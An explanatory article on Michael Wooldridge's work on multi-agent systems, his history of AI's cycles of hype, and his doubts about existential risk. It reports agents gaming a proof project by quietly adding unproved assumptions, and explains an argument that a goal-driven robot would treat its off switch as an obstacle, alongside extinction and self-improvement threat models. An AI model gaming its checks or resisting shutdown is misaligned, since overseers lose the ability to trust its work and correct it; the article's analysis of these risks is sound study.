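# Michael Wooldridge on the history of AI and existential risk

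## Who Michael Wooldridge is and what multi-agent systems are

Michael Wooldridge (born 1966) is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of Oxford. He helped found research on multi-agent systems, in which several computer programs, often with different interests, must cooperate, compete or negotiate. The public knows him for explaining artificial intelligence and for his scepticism about its existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He argues that the history of AI gives good reason to distrust large claims about it, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from more pressing harms.

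In his doctoral thesis at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-agent Systems* (1992), Wooldridge looked for a formal language in which to state and prove what a group of reasoning programs will do. The logics of belief of the time mostly treated a believer as a perfect reasoner who knows every consequence of what it believes, which no real program does. Wooldridge combined a weaker account of belief with temporal logic, which computer scientists use to describe programs that run indefinitely. He became a professor at Liverpool in 1999 and moved to Oxford in 2012, where he headed the computer science department from 2014 to 2018. By then his interests had shifted from logic towards game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In 2012 he won a five-year European grant titled "Reasoning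 about Computational Economies".

His best-known popular book, *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), appeared in the United States as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*. He gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a British series for young audiences, in 2023. The Royal Society awarded him its Michael Faraday Prize for science communication in 2025 and elected him a fellow in 2026. He also published a book on game theory in 2026.

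Dated records of Wooldridge's spoken views include his 2023 conversation with Jim Al-Khalili on the BBC's *The Life Scientific*, his Christmas Lectures that year and his 2026 Royal Society prize lecture. Some reports mention an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), but no such episode has been found. Third-party lists of the podcast's audio feed show no episode with his name in the title from April 2020 to 5 June 2024 or from 1 October 2024 to 2 November 2026. The first period ends with an episode on the control of language models, which LanguaTalk's *Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST)* dates to 5 June 2024. Published descriptions of the episodes between the two periods name other guests. These lists would not include an episode released only on the podcast's YouTube channel.

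### What counts as an agent

In the early 1990s researchers used the word "agent" for almost anything. Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, proposed a deliberately weak definition that most of them could accept. An agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of people, and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
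- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it does more than respond, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

They also give a stronger notion, which adds that designers describe the system in terms that normally apply to people, such as belief and intention.

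Wooldridge's textbook uses the thermostat as a test case. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on if it is too cold and off if it is not. It works without supervision, so it has modest autonomy, and it reacts to changes in temperature. It has no social ability, and it fails most clearly on pro-activeness. One could call 20 degrees its goal, but it has only one fixed response, so if someone leaves a window open it will run the boiler all night.

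A web search engine is far more complicated but does not do much better. Its crawlers move from page to page and update the index without anyone directing them, which is autonomy and reactivity of a sort. But the engine responds to the user only when it receives a query. Someone who types in a city and a date gets a list of links about flights, and nothing more until the next query. An agent in Wooldridge's sense would also compare the fares, notice a clash with a meeting, and perhaps negotiate with the airline's agent.

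Today's candidate for an agent is a large language model, a machine-learning system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which its makers then train further to be useful. It becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 such agents at the AI company Anthropic took 28.7 hours to reproduce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Each agent had a command line and a file editor on its own virtual machine. It could build its proof and have Lean check it (reactivity), and it claimed tasks and left notes for the others in a shared database (social ability). No researcher steered the work, but the agents' autonomy was limited because an automatic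 classifier checked every command before it ran and the machines had no internet access.

Pro-activeness is harder to judge. The agents had to work out for themselves how to get through 60 statements from a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, which took considerable initiative. But the surrounding software also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going, so it is hard to say how much of the persistence was the agent's own. Even so, these systems meet the 1995 definition far more fully than a thermostat or a search engine does.

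### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The four properties describe an agent from outside, while the belief-desire-intention model, which Wooldridge developed formally in *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000), describes how it works internally. The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who has formed an intention stops weighing the alternatives and starts working out how to achieve it. This is very useful for a creature or program with limited time to think.

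Take a robot that carries things around a hospital. The model has it run through a loop:

1. It updates its beliefs from what it senses. It now believes that a parcel for Ward B is at the front desk, that the east corridor is open and that its battery is at 40%.
2. It generates its desires, the things it might try to bring about given those beliefs: deliver the parcel, recharge, or return an empty trolley.
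3. It filters these down to an intention. The battery will last, so it commits to the parcel and drops the rest for now.
4. It makes a plan: go to the desk, pick up the parcel, take the east corridor, hand it over.
5. It carries out one step, senses again and updates its beliefs. If the corridor has closed, the plan no longer works but the intention still stands, so it plans a new route by the lift. If the ward has cancelled the order, the intention itself has lost its point and the robot gives it up.

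In step 5, it is hard to decide how often the agent should stop and reconsider. A robot that rethinks its intentions after every metre will hardly move, but if it never rethinks them, it will deliver parcels to wards that are now empty. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this tradeoff in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simulated grid world where opportunities to score appeared and vanished. "Bold" agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering, did best when the world changed slowly, while "cautious" agents, which reconsidered at every step, did better when it changed fast.

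The robot intends to deliver the parcel and believes that doing so will drain the battery, but it does not intend to drain the battery. If it did, it would look for another way to drain it when the delivery fell through. So the logic must allow an agent to intend $p$ and believe that $p$ brings $q$ with it, without intending $q$. Ordinary logics of necessity do not allow this, and much of the technical work of the 1990s went into building logics that do.

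### Why several agents are harder than one

A lone robot faces an environment that may be uncertain but has no aims. But if the hospital hires robots from two rival firms and they share a single lift, each robot's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If one goes first and the other waits, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. If both wait, both score 0. If both drive in at the same time, they jam the door and score −1 each.

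Game theory's usual answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ its choice and $s_{-i}^*$ everyone else's, the condition is

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative $s_i$. At the lift this gives two stable outcomes in which both robots make a definite choice: the first firm's robot goes first, or the second firm's does. The theory does not pick between them. The robots need a convention, or a way to talk. And stability is no guarantee of a good result, since in the prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating.

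The robots may not communicate honestly. If the hospital gives the lift to whichever robot reports the more urgent job, each firm will program its robot to exaggerate. One remedy is an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the lift is worth 5 to a robot. If the rival bids 3, the robot pays 3 whether it bids 5 or 50, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If the rival bids 7, the robot could win only by paying 7 for something worth 5. Bidding the true value is therefore never worse than lying. Multi-agent researchers took great interest in such rules because they work on software that its owners have designed to serve their own interests.

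Cooperation is no simpler, even when everybody wants it. Suppose any two of three firms can save £100 a day between them by pooling their robots, and all three together also save £100. However the three divide the money, some pair receives less than £100 and would do better to leave and split the full sum. The three pairs' demands add up to £300, which counts each firm twice, so the firms would need at least £150 to keep every pair content. *Computational Aspects of Cooperative Game Theory* (2011), which Wooldridge wrote with Georgios Chalkiadakis and Edith Elkind, adds a difficulty that economists had mostly been able to ignore. A group of $n$ agents contains $2^n - 1$ possible coalitions. With 30 agents that is over a billion, so a program cannot simply check them all each time it tests whether a deal will hold.

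### The agent teams of 2026

Early researchers in the field imagined that each person would have their own software agent as an assistant, and that these agents would arrange meetings, buy goods and settle conflicts by negotiating with each other. Researchers designed languages for the agents, with fixed meanings for acts such as "request" and "inform". They also designed protocols, such as the contract net of around 1980, in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it and the announcing agent awards the contract.

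The large agent teams of 2026 resemble this in some ways. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. The human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project also revealed 34 noteworthy places where the published arguments needed repair or a different route.

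Staff gave the agents an initial blueprint with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books, which is shown on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that the blueprint broke down into about 380 tasks, which agents claimed through GitHub Issues, a to-do list for programmers. Some agents split theorems into parts, some searched for existing results, and others wrote or reviewed proofs. An agent that needed an unproved theorem could pass the job of proving it to another agent. Human mathematicians dealt with the worst obstacles.

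Much of this is familiar from the older theory, including the division into roles and the handing out of tasks, though here agents claimed work instead of bidding for it as they would in the contract net. The need for a common record is also familiar. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque argued in *Teamwork* (1991) that members of a team must do more than share a goal: each must also be committed to letting the others know when the goal has been reached or has become impossible. Language-model agents ran into this problem. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes the platform behind Anthropic's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which, and duplicated work. The solution was a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it rested on.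 Martin explains that a general-purpose database was enough for the later team of 1,000. In both cases the engineers kept the team's record outside the agents, whereas Cohen and Levesque had relied on a commitment within each agent.

These agents don't use other parts of the theory. Nobody had to write a belief-desire-intention loop for them. A language model's working text may contain something like beliefs and plans, but no separate module stores them, and no logic guarantees that the agent will drop an intention once it becomes pointless. The special languages are no longer needed, because the models can already read English, code and database queries. Game theory is missing because all of Axiom's agents worked for Axiom, so they had no rivals to outbid or gains to divide.

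Having one owner does not remove every conflict, however. Early in the project, according to 机器之心, Axiom's agents would quietly add an unproved assumption to a statement and then prove the easier version. Lean would accept the proof because the reasoning was valid. This is like showing that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. Then, on 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the team completed only one milestone. The staff responded by dividing the work into smaller pieces and requiring agents to explain how the pieces would produce the result they needed.

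In terms of the hospital robot example, the agents' test for "delivered" no longer matched what the ward had ordered. Economists know a similar problem, in which employees paid by one measure neglect what it leaves out. Finishing a task was different from serving the project and easier to check, which is enough to explain the problem without supposing that the agents had selfish aims.

In the November experiment, Anthropic gave its 1,000 agents no structure beyond one lead and 999 helpers, and they used a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces) as the September team. But they began with 59 intermediate milestones already chosen and 47 lemmas already proved. Choosing the milestones is a large part of the planning, and the experiment didn't test how well a team would do without them. It therefore doesn't show that agents no longer need human managers.

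Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) doubt that central planning is the right approach for such projects, because large formalizations turn up surprises such as gaps in the published proofs. They propose a market in which agents collect bounties for their work. This would bring back the missing half of Wooldridge's subject, because an agent built to maximise its bounties would have reason to take the easy statements and leave the hard ones, or to withhold a useful lemma until the price went up. Someone would have to design the market's rules to make these tactics unprofitable.

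## What he draws from AI's cycles of promise and disappointment

Wooldridge builds his history of AI around approaches that disappointed the people who paid for them, and his own field grew up after several such disappointments. In the introduction to *The Road to Conscious Machines*, he recalls that when he told a colleague he was writing "the story of AI through failed ideas", she replied that it would be a very long book.

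In most of the failures, researchers find a method that works on small problems, promise that it will soon work on large ones, and lose much of their funding when it doesn't. The lean years that follow are known as an AI winter. In *The road to conscious machines*, a review of Wooldridge's book of the same name, the philosopher Roman Krzanowski (2021) blames the failures on mistaken ideas about how the mind works. That is true of some of them, but others came from a lack of computing power or data, so what we can learn from a failure depends on which of these caused it.

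### From Turing to the first AI winter

The story begins in 1935, when Alan Turing took up David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could answer every yes-or-no question in mathematics. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and proved that for some questions no such procedure exists. This machine became the model for the modern computer. In 1950 he proposed a test of machine intelligence in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. He expected that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes.

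The researchers who founded the field a few years later promised much more. In a book for Macmillan, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects their forecasts from the 1960s. John McCarthy set out to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

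Their method was symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and a program reasons with them. Many of these programs searched for a solution by listing the available moves, working out where each one led, and repeating this until some sequence reached the goal. This worked well for a simulated table with a few blocks on it. On larger problems, the number of sequences grew too fast for any computer to get through them, a problem known as combinatorial explosion.

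Take a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through $n$ cities. After fixing the starting city, he can visit the others in any order, and each route has the same length in reverse, so the number of different routes is

$$\frac{(n-1)!}{2}.$$

Ten cities give 181,440 routes, and a computer that checks a million routes a second gets through them in a fifth of a second. Twenty cities give about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which would take the same computer about 1,900 years. Faster hardware helps little. In those 1,900 years, a computer a thousand times as fast could check every route for 22 cities, but not for 23.

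This problem is different from the one in Turing's proof, though a review of Wooldridge's book in the New Statesman (2021) conflates them. No program can answer all of Turing's questions, however long it runs, whereas even a very simple program can find the shortest round trip given enough time. A cleverer program may therefore find it sooner. Michael Held and Richard Karp published one in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Sequencing Problems* (1962). It stores the best partial routes and reuses them, which cuts the work for 20 cities to roughly 400 million steps. The work still more than doubles with every extra city, so the method can handle more cities but soon reaches a limit too.

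In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and named combinatorial explosion as a main reason. Funding fell sharply and the first AI winter began. Krzanowski thinks Lighthill was essentially right about the research of that time.

### Expert systems and Cyc

The next wave of AI researchers tried to get round the search problem by giving programs detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, which meant they rarely had to search blindly. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used hundreds of hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Victor Yu and colleagues reported a blind test of it in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). Outside specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of the Stanford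 doctors in the comparison.

Results like this led companies to hope they could put their experts' knowledge into software. But someone had to interview experts to get each rule, and the finished system contained only those rules, so a medical program could recommend a drug even if it had no information that patients are alive.

Doug Lenat tried to fill this gap by brute force. According to a profile by the podcast Voices in AI, he founded the Cyc project in 1984 because the expert systems of the day seemed too slow and the neural networks too shallow. His team would write down everyday knowledge by hand, including what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it. They hoped that enough of this knowledge would produce human-level general intelligence.

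In *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville retell a famous example of what went wrong with Cyc. The program was working through a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Its rules said that people have no electrical parts. It treated Fred and the razor he was using as a single entity, found that this entity had electrical parts, and asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. A programmer can fix this with a rule that things people hold are not parts of them, but a story about a man with a pacemaker, which is electrical and inside him, would require another rule. People handle such cases without having learned a rule for each, and the Cyc team could not write rules fast enough to cover the exceptions that come up in ordinary life.

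The physicist and journalist Susan Curtis (2020), in *Can a machine think?*, reports that Cyc's knowledge was patchy and its answers were unpredictable. She also repeats Wooldridge's joke that the scientific unit for bogus claims is the micro-Lenat, because nothing could be as bogus as a whole Lenat.

### Robots that react

By the late 1980s the expert-systems boom was over and critics within AI were questioning symbolic methods altogether. In the extract *Hitting the Books*, Wooldridge presents the roboticist Rodney Brooks as the leading critic. Brooks objected that the simulated table of blocks, which resembles a small warehouse, leaves out everything that makes working in a real warehouse hard, above all perception. The program is given the exact position of every block, so it never has to find one in bad light. Wooldridge admits that he wrote papers about the simulated blocks himself.

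Brooks also attacked sense-reason-act loops like the hospital robot's. If the world changes while the machine is reasoning, the machine carries on as if nothing had happened. Brooks wanted robots that connect their sensors to their actions through layers of simple behaviours, so that intelligence would emerge from their interactions with the world. A robot vacuum cleaner can work this way, backing off when it bumps into something, returning to its dock when the battery is low, and otherwise wandering about. These ideas felt like heresy to Wooldridge, who was then a student. A colleague came back from a 1991 conference in Australia with news of a shouting match between students from Stanford, the home of logical AI, and students from MIT, where Brooks worked.

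The approach produced useful vacuum cleaners, but designers found it hard to extend because each new behaviour can interfere with every existing one. Ten behaviours make 45 pairs to check, and 50 make 1,225. Research on agents, including Wooldridge's, tried to combine quick reactions with some reasoning about goals.

### The three attempts with neural networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron had a single layer of adjustable connections. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. With two inputs, this amounts to drawing a straight line across a sheet of paper and outputting 1 for points on one side. No straight line can separate the cases where exactly one input is on from the cases where both or neither are, so the perceptron cannot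 learn even this simple rule. Minsky and Seymour Papert set out such limits in *Perceptrons* (1969), and interest in neural networks collapsed.

A second layer solves that problem. By the 1980s researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers, by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting the connection to reduce it. These networks were still small, and most of the field lost interest again. Writing for the OECD, the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus attributes the limit to computing power and training data. Researchers overcame it by combining algorithms improved over decades, graphics chips designed for video games, and far more data.

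The 2020 book ends with the third attempt, deep learning. In 2014 the company DeepMind showed a program that taught itself to play video games by trial and error. Its later program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, a board game with about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and suggest promising moves, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Combinatorial explosion remained, but learning had given programs a good way to avoid most of it. Developers then built large language models by applying deep learning to much of the text that people have written.

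### Two lessons that limit each other

Johnathan Bi, who interviewed Wooldridge in March 2025, draws two lessons from this history at the start of *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*. The first is that new forecasts should be treated with some skepticism, because bold forecasts have followed every breakthrough and raised expectations that later set the field back. Bi says this is partly why Wooldridge doubts that present AI will lead to a singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. The second is Wooldridge's claim that many abandoned methods were too early rather than wrong.

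The second lesson limits the first. By 2005 neural networks had failed twice, and anyone who simply counted failures would have bet against a third attempt and missed deep learning. The earlier failures were weak evidence of what the method could do with a million times the computing power. So the record is a much better reason to distrust a forecast's date than to think that what it predicts will never happen.

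Turing's forecast is a good example. No machine came close to meeting it in 2000, and it took about 25 years longer than he expected. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. According to Curtis, Wooldridge had written in 2020 that a machine would truly pass the test only if it could understand other people's beliefs and desires, and that this might remain a fantasy for many years. The 2025 result fulfils Turing's prediction, but five minutes of small talk may not meet Wooldridge's standard.

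Saying a method came "too early" can also become an excuse for any failure. The explanation is convincing only if someone can name what was missing and the method works once that is available. Neural networks pass this test, while Cyc mostly fails it. Lenat was right that machines needed a vast stock of everyday knowledge, but they eventually got it by training on text rather than from hand-written rules. Symbolic reasoning as a whole has done better than Cyc, as the proofs of 2026 show.

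How large should the discount be? Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, it puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The three forecasts by McCarthy, Simon and Minsky all failed, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next forecast of this kind a one in five chance of coming true. But the three men knew each other, wrote in the same decade and trusted the same methods. If their forecasts count as one failure, the chance rises to one in three. The rule assumes that we start out knowing nothing else, so these numbers are only illustrations, but neither is small enough to justify dismissing a forecast that would be catastrophic if it came true.

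The sample is also one-sided, because it leaves out people who predicted what machines could *not* do, and their record is bad too. The economist Daniel Susskind (2026) points out in a Gresham College lecture that economists once thought driving, medical diagnosis and identifying birds were safe from automation. Machines now do all three. Susskind thinks the economists were wrong because they assumed machines would have to think like people to outperform them. A fair use of history would give less weight to both kinds of forecast, including some of Wooldridge's.

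### How his 2020 judgements have fared

In the book's introduction, Wooldridge expected high-quality translation of live speech within a decade, called driverless cars a realistic prospect, and thought AI would transform health care. He wrote that robot butlers were not likely any time soon. These were sensible predictions, and driverless cars are already on the roads in several parts of the world.

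He was less accurate about the tasks he thought machines were far from mastering. Curtis reports two of these, understanding a story well enough to answer questions about it and interpreting what is really happening in a picture. Wooldridge explains the second in an extract from the book, *Why AI Can't Properly Translate Proust—Yet*. He gave Microsoft's CaptionBot a photo of the actor Matt Smith, dressed as Doctor Who, with an arm round an older man. The program named Smith and said that he was posing for a picture. A person would also notice that the rolled-up paper in Smith's pocket is probably a script, that the paper cup suggests a tea break, and that there must be a film crew nearby.

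Machines began to make this sort of inference within three years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a photo of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port, and the model explained why this was funny. Current models also answer questions about stories they have never seen. These results do not refute Wooldridge's other claim in the extract, that understanding means more than producing the right output for an input, since a person who sees the photo he discusses may remember watching the programme with their children. He adds that he is not saying AI can never understand. But a reader who took the book as a guide to what machines would soon be able to do would have been badly misled.

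His other example was the opening paragraph of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The 2019 version of Google Translate had the narrator "blow my light" instead of blowing out a candle. Wooldridge argued that a translator of Proust needs to know about French history and candlelit bedrooms, and that a neural network of that kind had no such knowledge. Language models now translate passages like this fluently, but this paragraph is no longer a good test because several English translations are easy to find online. It may have been a flawed test in 2019 too, since one clause of Google's version matches the professional translation word for word, which suggests that the clause was already in the program's training data.

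He also predicted that progress would take more than larger networks, more computing power or more data. It would require breakthroughs at least as dramatic as deep learning, and probably a way to join neural networks to explicitly written knowledge. Soon after the book came out, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. It could do many tasks when given a few examples in the prompt, so increasing size achieved much more than he had expected. His prediction about joining neural networks to explicit knowledge has held up better, because many of the strongest recent systems combine a neural network with explicit tools such as program code and proof checkers.

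### His later doubts and the results of 2026

In his prize lecture of February 2026, Wooldridge called current systems remarkable but said they fail many basic tests of rational intelligence. The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) lists his complaints that the systems cannot tell what is true, contradict themselves, have no sense of the limits of their knowledge and are very suggestible. His college's account, *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (Hertford College, 2026), adds that he contrasted pattern matching, which is how he thinks language models mostly work, with "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem.

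Nine months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

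It is hard to think of a more precise answer to a well-defined problem. Wooldridge could fairly reply that the guarantee comes from Lean, a symbolic system of the old kind, while the language model supplies the ideas. But this defence is limited, because Lean only checks the steps it is given, and combinatorial explosion had stopped the early programs in the search for good steps. The partnership also strongly supports his second lesson, since a neural network turned out to need a symbolic method that many people had written off.

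His complaint about truth has held up better outside mathematics, in fields where most claims have no checker. Adam Kalai and colleagues suggest a reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If this is right, the fault comes partly from how people score the models, and we have less reason to think it is a permanent limit of the technology.

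Paid work gives a broader test than mathematics. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%, which fitted Wooldridge's caution. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. In October 2025 a prediction of that score would have sounded much like Herbert Simon's, and anyone who heavily discounted it because of past failures would have been wrong. Still, the agent fell short on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver by computer, whereas Simon's prediction covered any work.

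Wooldridge's caution has held up best in robotics. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Language models can now control robots too, which makes it harder to call them disembodied, as Wooldridge did in February. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Because the humanoid was simulated, Brooks's old objection to the table of blocks still applies. The Mercedes robot worked in a real factory, but a production line is far tidier than a house, and the trial was only a proof of concept. Small error rates also add up. If a household robot got each step of a job right 96% of the time and could not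 recover from a mistake, it would finish a twenty-step job only 44% of the time.

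## Why he doubts that AI threatens human survival

Wooldridge's objections to the argument that AI could cause human extinction mostly concern one part of it, the claim that machines will improve themselves until nobody can control them. His objections are much weaker against the other parts.

### The argument he opposes

People put the argument in many ways, but most versions have four premises:

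1. AI may come to surpass people at nearly everything, including science, persuasion and war.
2. It may do so quickly, because AI systems will help to build better AI systems.
3. Its goals may conflict with ours.
4. We may be unable to stop it.

Some researchers think all of this is likely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. They expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a machine far beyond human ability. As evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, they cite Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

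None of the premises requires a conscious machine. If the hospital robot's only goal is to deliver the parcel, it fails whenever a porter switches it off on the way. A robot that plans well enough will therefore treat the off switch as an obstacle, like a closed corridor, whether or not it has feelings about the porter. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. But in this argument a "want" can simply be a goal that steers what the machine does, and a chess program already has such a goal.

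A chain of four premises may look fragile. If someone gives each of them a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625,$$

or about 6%. At 20% each it is 0.16%. So even a person who thinks every premise is probably false ends up with a chance above one in a thousand, and to get close to zero they must be almost sure that at least one premise is false. The argument can also do without the second premise. If machines took fifty years to surpass us instead of two, we would have longer to prepare, but their goals could still conflict with ours.

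### What he rejects and what he leaves alone

In March 2025 Bi asked Wooldridge why he had called the singularity "bullshit" in his book. Wooldridge described the popular story, in which machines become as intelligent as people, make themselves smarter, and spiral out of our control. He said he loved the *Terminator* films as much as anybody, but that the story was "deeply implausible". Before those films, in 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

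According to *Michael Wooldridge* (2021), a reader's note on the book, he doubts that AI threatens human survival mainly because predictions of a singularity mostly extend the trend in computer hardware, while AI is limited by software, which improves much more slowly. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a thousandfold gain in twenty years. But a faster computer running the same program mostly gets the same answers sooner. In the travelling salesman problem, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more cities.

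This was a good objection to anyone who predicted the date of the singularity from trends in chip speed. It is weaker for neural networks, because developers can turn faster hardware into better software by using the extra computing power to train better networks. The objection also assumes that people will keep writing the software at their usual pace, which contradicts the second premise.

He has milder doubts about whether AI will surpass people at nearly everything, and they mostly concern current methods. The chapter list for the same conversation, Bi's *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, includes the heading "Why Foundation Models Won't Lead to AGI". Foundation models are large general-purpose networks such as language models, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine about as capable as a person across most tasks. Someone can hold that view and still expect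 another method to succeed later.

Wooldridge barely challenges the premises about goals and control. It would be odd for him to deny that a machine's goals can conflict with ours, since he has spent his career on software whose owners want different things. He did offer Bi an explanation of why the fear is so popular. Bi compared people who worry about existential risk to Christians who expected the end of the world in 1999. Wooldridge agreed, and added that the story appeals to something almost primal, the parents' nightmare of a child who turns on them, which is also the plot of *Frankenstein*. He may well be right, but people can find a danger gripping whether or not it is real. Bi himself said that the comparison did not rule out a risk.

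### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Even if AI does much of the research on AI, progress need not run away. Each advance makes researchers faster, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas and leaves harder ones. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months, and each advance doubles the speed of research while making the next one $k$ times as much work. Then advance number $n$ takes

$$12 \times \left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^{n-1} \text{ months.}$$

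If $k$ is 1.5, the advances take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and the endless series would fit into four years. A singularity would look like this, though in reality progress would hit some physical limit first. If $k$ is 2, every advance takes a year. If $k$ is 3, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that believers in a singularity rely on implausible assumptions about growth. There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling chip density had come to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling made the next one only about 15% more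 work. If each doubling had also doubled the speed of chip research, which it did not, progress would have accelerated sharply. Harder ideas alone therefore don't rule out a singularity, because it also matters how much each advance speeds up research.

The best evidence on this came out in November 2026, after all of Wooldridge's statements discussed here. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

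This counts strongly against the objection in Wooldridge's book. He thought software would hold progress back while hardware raced ahead, but at Anthropic the hardware kept to its old pace and something else sped up. Some specialists also expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.)

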